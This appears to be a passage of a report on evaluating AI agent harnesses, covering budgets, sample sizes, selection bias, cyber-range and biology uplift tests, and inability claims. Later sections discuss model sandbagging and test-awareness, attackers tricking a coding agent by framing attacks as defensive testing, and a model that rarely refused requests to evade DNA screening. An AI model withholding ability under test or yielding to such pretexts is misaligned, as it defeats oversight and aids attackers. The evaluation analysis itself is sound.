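The evaluator first writes down the prompt, tools, memory policy, budget and number of attempts for the baseline that the richer interface has to beat. The choice of baseline can determine the measured gain. For example, Agent S4's gain shrank greatly once the baseline could also run code.

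The evaluator does all tuning on development tasks, then freezes both harnesses and runs them on the same test tasks, with the same model version, budget and grader. Pairing the runs this way prevents either harness from benefiting from easier tasks.

Changing one thing at a time shows which change helped, but the evaluator also has to try changes together. Suppose an agent looks for faults in programs, with or without a debugger, and gets these (invented) scores:

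| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 20% | 24% |
| Debugger | 22% | 45% |

The debugger alone adds 2 points and the larger budget alone adds 4, so someone who tested them separately would expect a score of 26% with both, but the actual score is 45%. This could happen if the debugger prints long reports. An agent with a small budget would run out of tokens before it could act on them, and an agent with a large budget but no debugger would have little use for the extra tokens.

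Testing every combination soon takes many tests, since five changes have 32 combinations. A smaller plan tests only seven: no changes, all five, and the five combinations that leave out one change. This plan can underrate a change if another does the same job, as may have happened with notes and private reasoning in Lencevicius's experiment.

### Varying the budget as well as the tools

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured how much a larger inference budget improves performance in different fields. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the harness returned whether a submitted answer was right (or, on HealthBench, a score). In the other, it only acknowledged the answer. Every run used compaction, and the model could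 submit up to 999 answers.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
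| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The budgets grew by very different factors, so the gains aren't directly comparable. TerminalBench's budget rose by less than half, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. HealthBench's budget rose more than 600-fold and produced almost no gain. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and has a margin of error of 11 points either way. On a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

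The models gained more from trying again when they received feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each one was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Even the 9.3-point figure overstates the gain, because the study counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, whether or not the model could have identified the correct one.

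How the models used their tokens also mattered. Splitting the budget for one long attempt among ten short ones raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, again counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. On FrontierMath, it raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the six models did worse. Short attempts may end before a model makes progress on a problem that needs a long chain of work.

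Newer models usually pulled further ahead at large budgets, so a test with one small budget can understate progress between generations.

The study used the same simple harness throughout, so it doesn't show how tools and budgets interact. But its use of compaction illustrates why evaluators should vary them together. Without compaction, an attempt may end when the context window fills, with much of its budget unspent, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that a larger budget doesn't help. It is better to run both the baseline and the richer harness at several budgets and publish a curve for each. The curves may cross, because a harness with many tools can do worse than the baseline on a small token budget and better on a large one.

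### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose the baseline would solve 30% of all possible tasks of some kind and the richer harness 38%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each harness gets its own set of tasks, the number needed per harness is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With 0.30 and 0.38, n is about 550. Many agent benchmarks are much smaller than that. Detecting a gain half as large would take about four times as many tasks.

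Pairing, which means running both harnesses on the same tasks, can reduce this number considerably because only the tasks where their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose that on 12% of tasks only the richer harness succeeds, and on 4% only the baseline does. The net gain is still eight points, but about 195 tasks are enough. If success with one harness were independent of success with the other, their results would differ on about 45% of tasks and the evaluator would again need about 550.

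Repeating each task reduces the noise from run to run but doesn't make the set of tasks more varied, so running 100 tasks five times each is not as good as running 500 different tasks once.

METR relies on a similar argument when it compares models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* criticises METR's wide margins of error. In a reply on LessWrong, METR agrees that they are large but attributes them mostly to uncertainty about its tasks. All the models face much the same tasks, so this uncertainty partly cancels out when models are compared, and METR says the differences between them are generally significant.

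### Picking a winner by luck

Suppose an evaluator tries ten harnesses on 50 tasks each, and each has a true success rate of 30%. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate, so the best-scoring harness will appear to solve about 40% of tasks, a ten-point gain due entirely to luck. The gain would be smaller if the harnesses tended to succeed on the same tasks.

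Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, studied this bias in a similar problem, choosing the best of 21 models for each question. They approximate the bias as

σ√(2 ln L / G),

where L is the number of candidates, G the number of runs for each, and σ the standard deviation of a single run. For the ten harnesses this gives 14 points, which is too high because the approximation is poor for short lists. It does show how the bias behaves. Adding candidates increases it slowly, and quadrupling the runs halves it.

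Across 16 benchmarks, correcting for the bias lowered the average score only from 89.4% to 88.8%. On BigCodeBench, a difficult programming test, it lowered the score from 53.6% to 49.1%. Fowler and colleagues corrected the scores by estimating what they would be with unlimited runs, and checked the estimate against a statistical model of the questions. They acknowledge that the estimate is uncertain because they had only ten runs per question.

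Someone comparing harnesses can rerun the winner on fresh tasks, where its expected score falls back to 30%. This removes the bias, but the score is still noisy. With 24 final tasks, as in the 4–72–24 split of a hundred tasks, the margin of error is about 18 points either way.

Another mistake is to count a task as solved if any of the ten harnesses solved it, then present the total as what one harness could do. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) separates this hindsight score from the score for choosing one option in advance. If ten options each succeed 10% of the time, choosing one in advance gives 10%. The hindsight score is about 65% if the successes are independent, and can be anywhere from 10% to 100% depending on how they overlap.

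The difference can be much smaller in practice. For 11 open models on three question sets, Chen estimates that hindsight added 0.4 to 5.1 points to the score from a perfect choice of one model per question. The hindsight score is also the right one for some attackers, because someone who can try all ten harnesses on a practice copy of the target and see which one breaks in doesn't have to commit to one in advance.

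Automated harness building makes both mistakes easier, because it tries many harnesses and uses their scores to guide changes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, criticise earlier studies for tuning and scoring on the same tasks, and for not giving the original harness an equal budget for extra attempts. They tested one such method on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models. When the method had access to test results for the tasks it was scored on, the evolved harness averaged 69.7% on a single attempt, and the original averaged 67.6%. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, evolution reached 79.0%, but running the original harness five times reached 82.0%.

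They then used 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final score. The original and evolved harnesses both averaged 63.2%. This result provides no evidence that the method found a better harness for new tasks, although a test with 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of a few points.

### How large the gains have been

In a study published in March 2024, METR built agents from several versions of GPT-4 and tested them on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as programming puzzles, server repairs and research questions. It had not used any of these tasks to develop the agents. In a basic harness with a command line and Python, GPT-4's base model solved 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. That gain came from OpenAI's post-training (the further training that teaches a base model to follow instructions), which changed the model's weights, not the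 interface.

METR then adjusted the harness's prompts and added tools for editing files, browsing, viewing images and structuring the model's reasoning. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. Together these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two public harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than the basic harness.

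METR took the small gain as tentative evidence that these methods cannot easily make a well-trained model much more capable. But each score had a margin of error of six points either way, so if the two scores were independent, the true gain could have been from about zero to 16 points. An unpaired comparison on 195 tasks would detect a real eight-point gain only about 40% of the time. METR also expected substantial room for improvement, partly because it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service.

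*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a review of such techniques, reports more impressive results. It converts each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain" so that techniques tested on different benchmarks can be compared. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score using a technique, and a model without the technique would need an estimated training compute of C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

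For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a small model, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing to train. Toolformer's gain on those tests is therefore more than 20.

Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. Having a trained checker choose the best of 100 solutions gave a gain above 26 on a mathematics test, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

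Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. Many of the figures are lower bounds, because the researchers could only compare against larger models that had published results. Most of the techniques help mainly in particular fields, while extra training tends to help with everything.

Compute-equivalent gain can also make a modest improvement look large when extra training compute adds little to a benchmark score. If ten times the training compute adds 20 points, a technique that adds five points has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.8 (10 to the power 5/20). If ten times the compute adds only five points, the same technique has a gain of 10.

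According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best public harnesses in late 2024 raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, by almost 40% over a minimal ReAct agent. The gap has since shown signs of closing. The institute can't tell whether harnesses now matter less, the benchmark has become too easy, or harness builders haven't caught up with the newest models.

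More recent comparisons of general coding harnesses have found little difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether commercial coding agents outperform the harnesses METR normally uses. It compared time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in ReAct. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, in which copies of the model suggest and rate several actions before each step.

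METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data to see how much they might be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is about what two equally good harnesses would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Raising the limit for Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its result. Earlier tests with other models had found no major improvement either.

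METR suggests that these products did no better because people mostly use them interactively. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply. METR also thinks its versions of the two products were rough, and that better prompts could improve them moderately. Its preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so averaging over several models could hide gains and losses that cancel out.

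Yang, Yu and Desell similarly found that coding agents did about as well without their specialised tools. In all these cases, the simpler harness already let the model run commands and see the results.

### Why one change can add sixty points or none

A wider channel helps only on tasks where the old channel was the obstacle. Let b be the share of all tasks that the model fails because of that channel, s the share of those that it solves once the channel is open, and h the share of all tasks that it used to solve but now fails. Then

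gain = b × s − h.

If a harness's poor memory causes a model to fail 80% of the tasks, and the model can solve three-quarters of those when it remembers what it has learned, fixing the memory raises the success rate by 60 percentage points. If poor memory causes only 4% of the tasks to fail, and the model can solve half of those with the fix, the gain is 2 points. A confusing new tool that makes the model fail 2% of the tasks it would otherwise solve would cancel that gain.

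This would explain why GPT-6 Astra gained so much on ARC-AGI-3 from a harness that preserved its reasoning, while coding agents gained so little from elaborate software. It also fits the other half of the study by Wang and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.8 revised its own memory, skills and tools while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Its average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same limit on actions. The model was meant to adapt to each game, so the result doesn't show that the revised harnesses would help with new games. Wang and colleagues suspect that harness evolution failed on Terminal-Bench because a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve.

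An evaluator can estimate b from transcripts before running a large experiment. If a model fails 70% of its tasks, and a blocked channel seems to have caused 3 of 50 randomly chosen failures, then b is about 4%, and opening that channel will probably raise the success rate by no more than about 4 percentage points. The estimate may be too low, because an agent that fails early in a task never reaches later steps where the blocked channel might also have stopped it.

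## What richer tools changed in cyber and biology tests

In 2024, two Google researchers gave a language model a debugger and a few other tools, and its score on one set of hacking tests rose twentyfold. Later models needed less such help, and by December 2026 two of them had broken into a well-defended practice network in every run they finished. The evidence from biology is much more limited, partly because a model usually needs a person to do the laboratory work.

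### Project Naptime

CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta released in 2024, tested whether models could find and exploit memory errors, a common type of software flaw, in short programs. The models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. It gave the model a program's entire source code and required a single answer in a fixed format. The model couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an answer that was nearly right.

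In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand published results from their own harness, Naptime. It let the model reason in writing, take up to 16 steps per attempt and use four tools:

- A code browser finds a function's source code and the places that use it. This widens what the model receives, though the test programs were so short that the model hardly needed it.
- A Python interpreter does exact calculations and builds precise inputs for the program, which widens what the model can do.
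- A debugger shows the state of the program as it runs, so the model gets feedback on its ideas.
- A reporter submits the model's answer for an automatic check. Because the check is reliable, evaluators can run many attempts and pick out any that worked.

The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. The memory corruption figures come from a corrected version of the tests.

| Test and model | No tools, 1 attempt | No tools, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
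|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Buffer overflow: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Buffer overflow: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Memory corruption: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
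| Memory corruption: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Memory corruption: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The twentyfold gain compares the 0.05 that GPT-4 Turbo scored in Meta's paper with the 1.00 it reached in Naptime with at least ten attempts, so it reflects both the tools and the extra attempts. With 20 attempts both with and without the tools, the gain is fivefold. The tools still made a large difference. Every success without them earned only half marks, so GPT-4 Turbo went from fully solving none of the buffer overflow tests to solving all of them.

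Tools account for only part of the gain on memory corruption that Glazunov and Brand report, from the previous best score of 0.24 to 0.76. GPT-4 Turbo itself had scored 0.16 on a single attempt. Before the model had any tools, software that detects memory errors more reliably raised this to 0.32, and allowing 20 attempts raised it to 0.42. Adding the tools raised it to 0.76. Some of the programs also had an unintended weakness that was easy to trigger. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the scores with 20 attempts fell to 0.32 without tools and 0.55 with them.

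Tools and extra attempts helped more together than separately. On the corrected memory tests, GPT-4 Turbo did only slightly better with a single attempt in Naptime than with a single attempt without tools, and two other models did worse. Without tools, scores had levelled off by 20 attempts. In Naptime, each new attempt could investigate a different idea and check it against the running program.

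The weakest model gained little, partly because, as Glazunov and Brand note, smaller models struggled to chain several tool calls together. Another cause was that the prompt for the buffer overflow tests left out that the model had to exploit a flaw. Adding a sentence to explain this raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score after 20 attempts from 0.26 to 0.72.

These were still small, artificial puzzles. Every program contained a flaw, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look. Glazunov and Brand thought models would have to improve substantially before they could make a meaningful difference to their team's daily work.

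### From a custom toolkit to a command line

Attacking a whole network takes many more steps than crashing one program. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs* (2025) tested models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, and introduced a toolkit called Incalmo. A model using Incalmo gives high-level instructions, such as "scan the network", and specialised software agents turn them into detailed commands.

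Anthropic reports that, without Incalmo, none of six models completed a multistage attack on any of the ten networks. With it, models achieved at least some of their goals on nine. Incalmo handled much of the work of the attacks, and its developers had built some of its tools with these scenarios in mind. The results suggest that models could already plan such attacks but couldn't carry them out through an ordinary command line.

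By January 2026, that was no longer always true. In Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 used only a command line and standard open-source security tools to steal all the simulated personal data in a recreation of the Equifax breach, a major theft of consumer records. It succeeded in two of five trials. Claude Sonnet 3.5, released about a year earlier, had failed all five trials without the toolkit.

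On five of the nine networks in the later tests, Sonnet 4.5 still made no progress without the Incalmo toolkit. But the earlier experiments with Incalmo had given some warning of what a later model would do without the toolkit, and tests with a plain command line would not have.

Attackers also build harnesses. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an operation in which attackers built one around a commercial coding agent and tricked the model by presenting the work as defensive security testing.

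### AISI's network ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network where people or models can practise attacks. On AISI's ranges, newer models soon completed tests that earlier ones couldn't.

| Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
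| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones has 32 steps. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 and Opus 4.6 an average of 16. Counting only full completions would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that failed at the first step. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Its weights had changed, so the harness isn't the only cause of its better results and may not have contributed at all.

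Zero Energy is a much harder target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the range has stronger security controls and no planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which adds that an infrastructure problem cut short one GPT-6 Astra run.

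The Astra models started with a computer that had network access and standard security tools, but no login details for the target. They ran experiments on the defences and built or repaired their own tools, as Help Net Security reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Two years earlier, people had to supply specialised tools before models could make much progress on far simpler targets.

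GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure in Engadget's headline, and cost about $50.

GPT-6.2 Astra's runs used a median of 73.1 million tokens, and about half would have failed if AISI had stopped them at 50 million, assuming the model spent its tokens in the same way. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in the separate, narrower tests it uses to track progress over time. It says this limit and its simple harness understate what models can do but keep the results comparable. On the earlier ranges, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought scores would probably have kept rising beyond that.

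AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, measured the effect of token budget more closely. In AISI's tests, which used compaction, raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve an additional 8% or so of the tasks. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, but a full evaluation needs many runs.

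AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, it suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That budget is 25 times larger, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points. Another 25 points would then require a budget of 1.25 billion tokens. The trend can't continue past 100%, and a model may stop improving long before that.

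A larger budget doesn't explain all the results, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy. But AISI says that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could each improve results on the range. The Astra models already succeeded every time, so they could improve only by attacking faster or more cheaply. Revealing any further ability would require a harder network.

A configuration error in the range also let the Astra models reach protected internal systems from the start, as if they had already gained a foothold. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no security staff or AI defender responded to the attack. An important Windows protection was switched off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud identity services, which most real organisations use.

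Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said it gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

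Models still fail many of the tasks in other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the highest category. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models in June on a public set of ranges. The models missed hidden parts of the target, struggled with long chains of actions and varied greatly from run to run. These results predate both Astra models, so they are a poor guide to how those models would perform on the same ranges.

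More people can now carry out less advanced attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that unaided attacks on weakly defended company networks are no longer limited to a few closed models. It draws on a joint British and American test from July, reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3's weights are openly available, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model in a harness of their choice.

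### A trial with 153 novices

When a novice uses a chatbot in a laboratory, the novice is part of the interface, because the model receives only what the novice types or photographs and can act only through the novice.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this arrangement in a randomised trial. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants worked alone and received safety training but no technical instruction. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models, and the other 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and both groups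 received four hours of training in using language models.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or a large handicap.

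The trial had little statistical power because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results point to a modest benefit. On one of the core tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got at least slightly further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An analysis that combined all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

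The participants probably didn't get the best out of the models. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded an image, although judging the health of cells is partly a visual skill. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, about 2% of what GPT-6.2 Astra used in a median run on Zero Energy. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models also made mistakes that better questions might not have prevented, such as recommending unsuitable materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

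The trial therefore gives some evidence about novices with mid-2025 chatbots. Participants got access to GPT-5 only two weeks before the trial ended, and the trial didn't test anything released since then. A skilled biologist might ask better questions and catch more errors. An agent with laboratory software could check a design before anyone built it, and automated equipment could do the novice's manual work. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate or as a guide to models with additional scaffolding and tools.

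The trial also made some things easier than a real attacker would find them. The laboratory was already equipped, the researchers supplied the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. So a larger benefit on individual tasks wouldn't necessarily mean that a novice could complete a dangerous project.

### Testing models in simulated laboratories

Newer tests measure what a model can do without a novice. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test by Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator. Sequitur measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, using harmless stand-in organisms. The trial by Hong and colleagues did not test the model working alone, but a simulation may leave out the practical mishaps that caused many of the novices in that trial to fail.

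OpenAI also ran two exploratory tests of research ability. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The 21 experimental results come from seven academics and are unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, but such a small set gives only a rough measure of its ability. EUREKA-Bench measures whether a model can develop new computational methods in biology and scores their accuracy and novelty separately. A good result on either test would show that a model could help with research, but not whether anyone could use that help to cause harm.

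SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, independently assessed the same model in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found that the model remained highly capable, with some scores higher and others lower than those of earlier models, and no distinct jump in ability. SecureBio tested several versions that shared the same underlying model, including one without biological safeguards.

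Comparing these versions exposed a fault in the safeguards. In one early version, OpenAI had turned off the separate classifiers that screen biological requests, and the model itself rarely refused requests for help evading DNA suppliers' checks. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

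SecureBio had three working weeks between receiving access and delivering its final report, and an updated version of the model arrived partway through. The European code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

### System cards and their critics

A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that inform OpenAI's decisions about risk thresholds from additional tests included for information. OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the highest, in cybersecurity and the lower High threshold in biology and chemistry.

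Weak elicitation matters more for the biology decision, because a model that falls short of the Critical threshold might cross it with better tools or more effort. OpenAI had earlier allowed for this kind of uncertainty in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when it announced in August that it couldn't rule out critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, based on internal tests and expert assessments.

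In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi questions how far to trust the biology results. Compared with earlier results, scores fell slightly on the tests for the High threshold and rose slightly on those for the Critical threshold. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. He thinks this raises the possibility of sandbagging. He doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident about it.

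Sandbagging is a reasonable worry, but a small drop in scores is weak evidence of it, since chance or changes in training could also cause one. SecureBio found no jump in ability, which makes the card's results somewhat more credible, but a model that recognises OpenAI's tests may recognise SecureBio's too.

AISI is more explicit about the limits of its results. It calls the Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post reports in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and thinks the Astra models' abilities probably exceed what it has shown. OpenAI takes a similar view of one-time elicitation in its *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's January report on Sonnet 4.5 gives results with and without the custom toolkit, so readers can see which failures disappeared when the model had better tools.

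AISI also criticises evaluation reports for leaving out the limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the evaluator stopped it too soon. Some organisations now publish them, but AISI says the practice isn't yet consistent.

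## What may be claimed when no dangerous ability is found

A single success proves that a model has a dangerous ability. Failures prove much less, because they only put an upper bound on how often the model succeeds under the conditions evaluators tried. Developers still use failures to support inability claims, which are claims that a model can't do a harmful task and is therefore safe to train, release or keep.

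### No success in 100 runs

Suppose a model attacks a practice network 100 times in one harness and never gets in. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3%, so 3% is the 95% upper limit on the success rate for that harness. As a rule of thumb, the limit after n runs without a success is 3/n.

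If all 100 test runs fail, the upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3% per run. A real attacker may also get 100 tries, and if the true rate is that high, at least one try succeeds about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). This chance is 95% for any number of test runs if the attacker gets as many tries, because the upper limit is defined as the rate at which that many runs would produce at least one success 95% of the time. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance overall, the evaluators would need about 5,840 runs without a success. At $168 each, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened network, those runs would cost almost $1 million.

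If the 100 runs used 100 different networks rather than one, the 3% limit applies to the average success rate over networks of that kind. The model might still break into one type in fifty every time and never into the rest, and an attacker who can choose a target would choose that type.

None of these limits apply to an untested harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one ARC-AGI-3 game in a plain harness and 97.1% in a harness that let it analyse its past moves with code. Thousands more runs in the plain harness would probably not have revealed that ability.

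### The premises of an inability claim

A test score is a lower bound on what a model could do with better tools. In contrast, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly particular models will behave in a particular deployment. To get from the lower bound to the upper one, an evaluator needs four premises:

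- The tasks stand for the harm, so a model that fails them can't cause it.
- The testers are at least as capable as the relevant users.
- The model isn't withholding its ability.
- Users won't get better tools during the period that the claim covers.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers should have to publish and justify such assumptions. They think the assumptions may be justifiable when the danger is people misusing a model, but see no current way to justify them when the danger is a model acting on its own.

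The first premise holds only if the harm requires success at the tested task. Suppose a model fails to write an exploit for a company's server. An attacker could still have it write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password, which the test did not measure. The best tasks for ruling out a danger are therefore easy steps that every route to the harm must include, though a harm with many routes may have few such steps. For misuse, evaluators need to think of every route an attacker could find, but a model acting on its own might find routes no person has considered.

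To support the second premise, Redwood Research suggests comparing the testers' labour and skill with those of likely attackers. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more expertise than all the lone terrorists likely to use a model. Barnett and Thiergart add that developers can give testers advantages that the public lacks, such as a model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. Neither approach does much to establish an upper limit on what a state could do.

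A large public also tries things that no team thinks of. For example, a journalist testing her own drafts helped to reveal how well Claude Opus 4.7 recognises authors. Redwood Research accepts that contractors can't match the whole open-source community, but points out that they can use whatever it publishes. This is a good answer for published methods, but it doesn't cover methods that attackers keep secret.

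On the third premise, Redwood Research argues in a post that if a model withholding its abilities does badly on many tasks, ordinary training will probably remove the behaviour, and if it does badly on only a few, those scores may look suspicious beside its other results and those of earlier models. Redwood also treats a model's inability to devise a withholding strategy as evidence that it isn't withholding, and judged that models at the time were barely capable of such reasoning. That evidence is weaker now, because GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

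The fourth premise is true only for a limited time. Redwood Research deals with this by treating a changing deployment as a series of short, fixed periods and testing again as conditions change. For a claim that covers the next six months, the evaluator also has to forecast how much tools will improve.

### Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

Evaluators can't easily check whether an ordinary model is withholding abilities, because they don't know what it may be hiding. Researchers have therefore built models with known hidden abilities and tried to recover those abilities.

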